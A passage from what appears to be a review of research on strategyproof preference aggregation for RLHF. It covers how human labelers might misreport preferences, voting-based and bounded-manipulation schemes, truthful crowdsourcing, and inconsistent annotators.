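Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a strategyproof alternative that needs neither payments nor a box. For each prompt the model will face, the server uses each labeler's reported weights to work out which of two responses they would prefer, then chooses between the responses by a vote. The voting rule can be majority rule, a random draw of one labeler, or any other rule under which extra support never makes a response less likely to be chosen and unanimous support guarantees that it is. A labeler's utility is a sum over prompts, and on each prompt they do best by voting for the response they prefer, so they do best overall by reporting their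 true weights, which casts all of these votes correctly.

Each vote has only two options, so the 1/k bound does not apply. But a language model can usually answer a prompt in a vast number of ways, and with three or more options the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem becomes relevant again. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that the server knows labelers' reported weights exactly and knows which prompts the model will face.

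The server can carry out the random draw with one model instead of a separate model for each labeler. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model that responds at random with suitable probabilities can give every labeler the same expected utility as the draw would, either exactly or as closely as desired.

Voting ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose four labelers slightly prefer one response, by 0.1 each, and a fifth prefers the other by 10. Following a random labeler produces the first response 80% of the time, which gives lower total welfare than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a random labeler can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the optimal welfare. The 1/k guarantee fails here because they measure utility relative to a coin toss, so utility can be negative.

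The loss was limited on the four datasets the researchers examined, which record people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. The last dataset covers 2,387 annotators, whose preferences the researchers described with 15 features. Some of these annotators still did worse than under random responses. The same was true under ordinary RLHF and under the policy with the highest total welfare. The researchers fitted weights to the recorded choices and calculated each policy from those weights. The results therefore measure the loss from strategyproofness when people answer honestly, but not whether strategyproofness would make them honest.

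### How manipulable ordinary training is

Ordinary RLHF pools comparisons without recording who made them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the resulting model gives labelers the same expected utility as a system that answers each prompt by asking a random labeler, if training and deployment use the same mix of prompts. RLHF would therefore be strategyproof if labelers always chose the response they preferred. But honest labelers in the Bradley–Terry model sometimes choose the response they like less, so they can gain by feigning certainty. With five labelers and a single prompt, if someone who would honestly pick a response 73% of the time always picks it instead, the model's probability of giving that response rises by 5.4 percentage points.

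This result assumes that the model samples responses with the probabilities it has learned. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider a model that always gives the response with the highest learned reward. Earlier work had shown that training such a model amounts to a Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites this connection as a reason for annotators to misreport. With 100 candidate responses, one lie under the Borda count can have the same effect as up to 98 extra honest ballots. The incentive to lie therefore depends on how strongly training pushes the model towards the top-scoring response.

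Kim and colleagues do not try to remove this incentive but limit what a group can achieve by lying. If a share w of the labelers have the same favourite response, then however they misreport, the model should give that response with probability at most

γw + (1 − γ),

for some fixed γ above 0. With γ = 0.5, a group of 10% could raise the probability to 55% at most. Ordinary RLHF fails this test for every γ. So does Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons.

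Following a randomly chosen labeler satisfies Kim and colleagues' limit with γ = 1, but the server cannot do this with pooled comparisons, because different rankings can produce the same comparisons. Suppose half the labelers rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison is then a tie, as it would be if the rankings were B, A, C and C, A, B, where A is nobody's favourite. Kim and colleagues instead work out which group sizes are consistent with the comparisons, build a policy from those sizes, and prove that it satisfies the limit for some γ.

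### Labelers in practice

When a question has a right answer, checking workers' answers against the facts can replace payments as an incentive for honesty. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study workers who judge, for example, which of two traffic reports is correct. The platform later learns the truth from road sensors and gives more weight to workers who were accurate. Workers who want influence in later rounds do best by reporting what they believe.

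Over T rounds, the accumulated loss from not relying on the most accurate worker grows as √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Under the median, the average loss does not shrink to zero, because the median never gives the most accurate worker extra weight. The scheme can't settle disputes about values, because no later sensor reading can show who was right.

Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk lie about their background or experience to get better-paid tasks. This shows that annotators respond to incentives, but those workers wanted money, not influence over a model.

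Many honest answers may not express a stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment of whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This weakens the assumption that each labeler has fixed weights. Inconsistency also makes exaggeration more effective, because under the Bradley–Terry model, inconsistent answers imply weak preferences. When the server maximises total reward, an honest but unsure labeler therefore has less influence than a dishonest labeler who answers confidently.

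Feedback from a chatbot's ordinary users is even harder to protect from strategic labeling. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are infeasible when users are anonymous. The Pessimistic Median of MLEs would also need many comparisons from each user.
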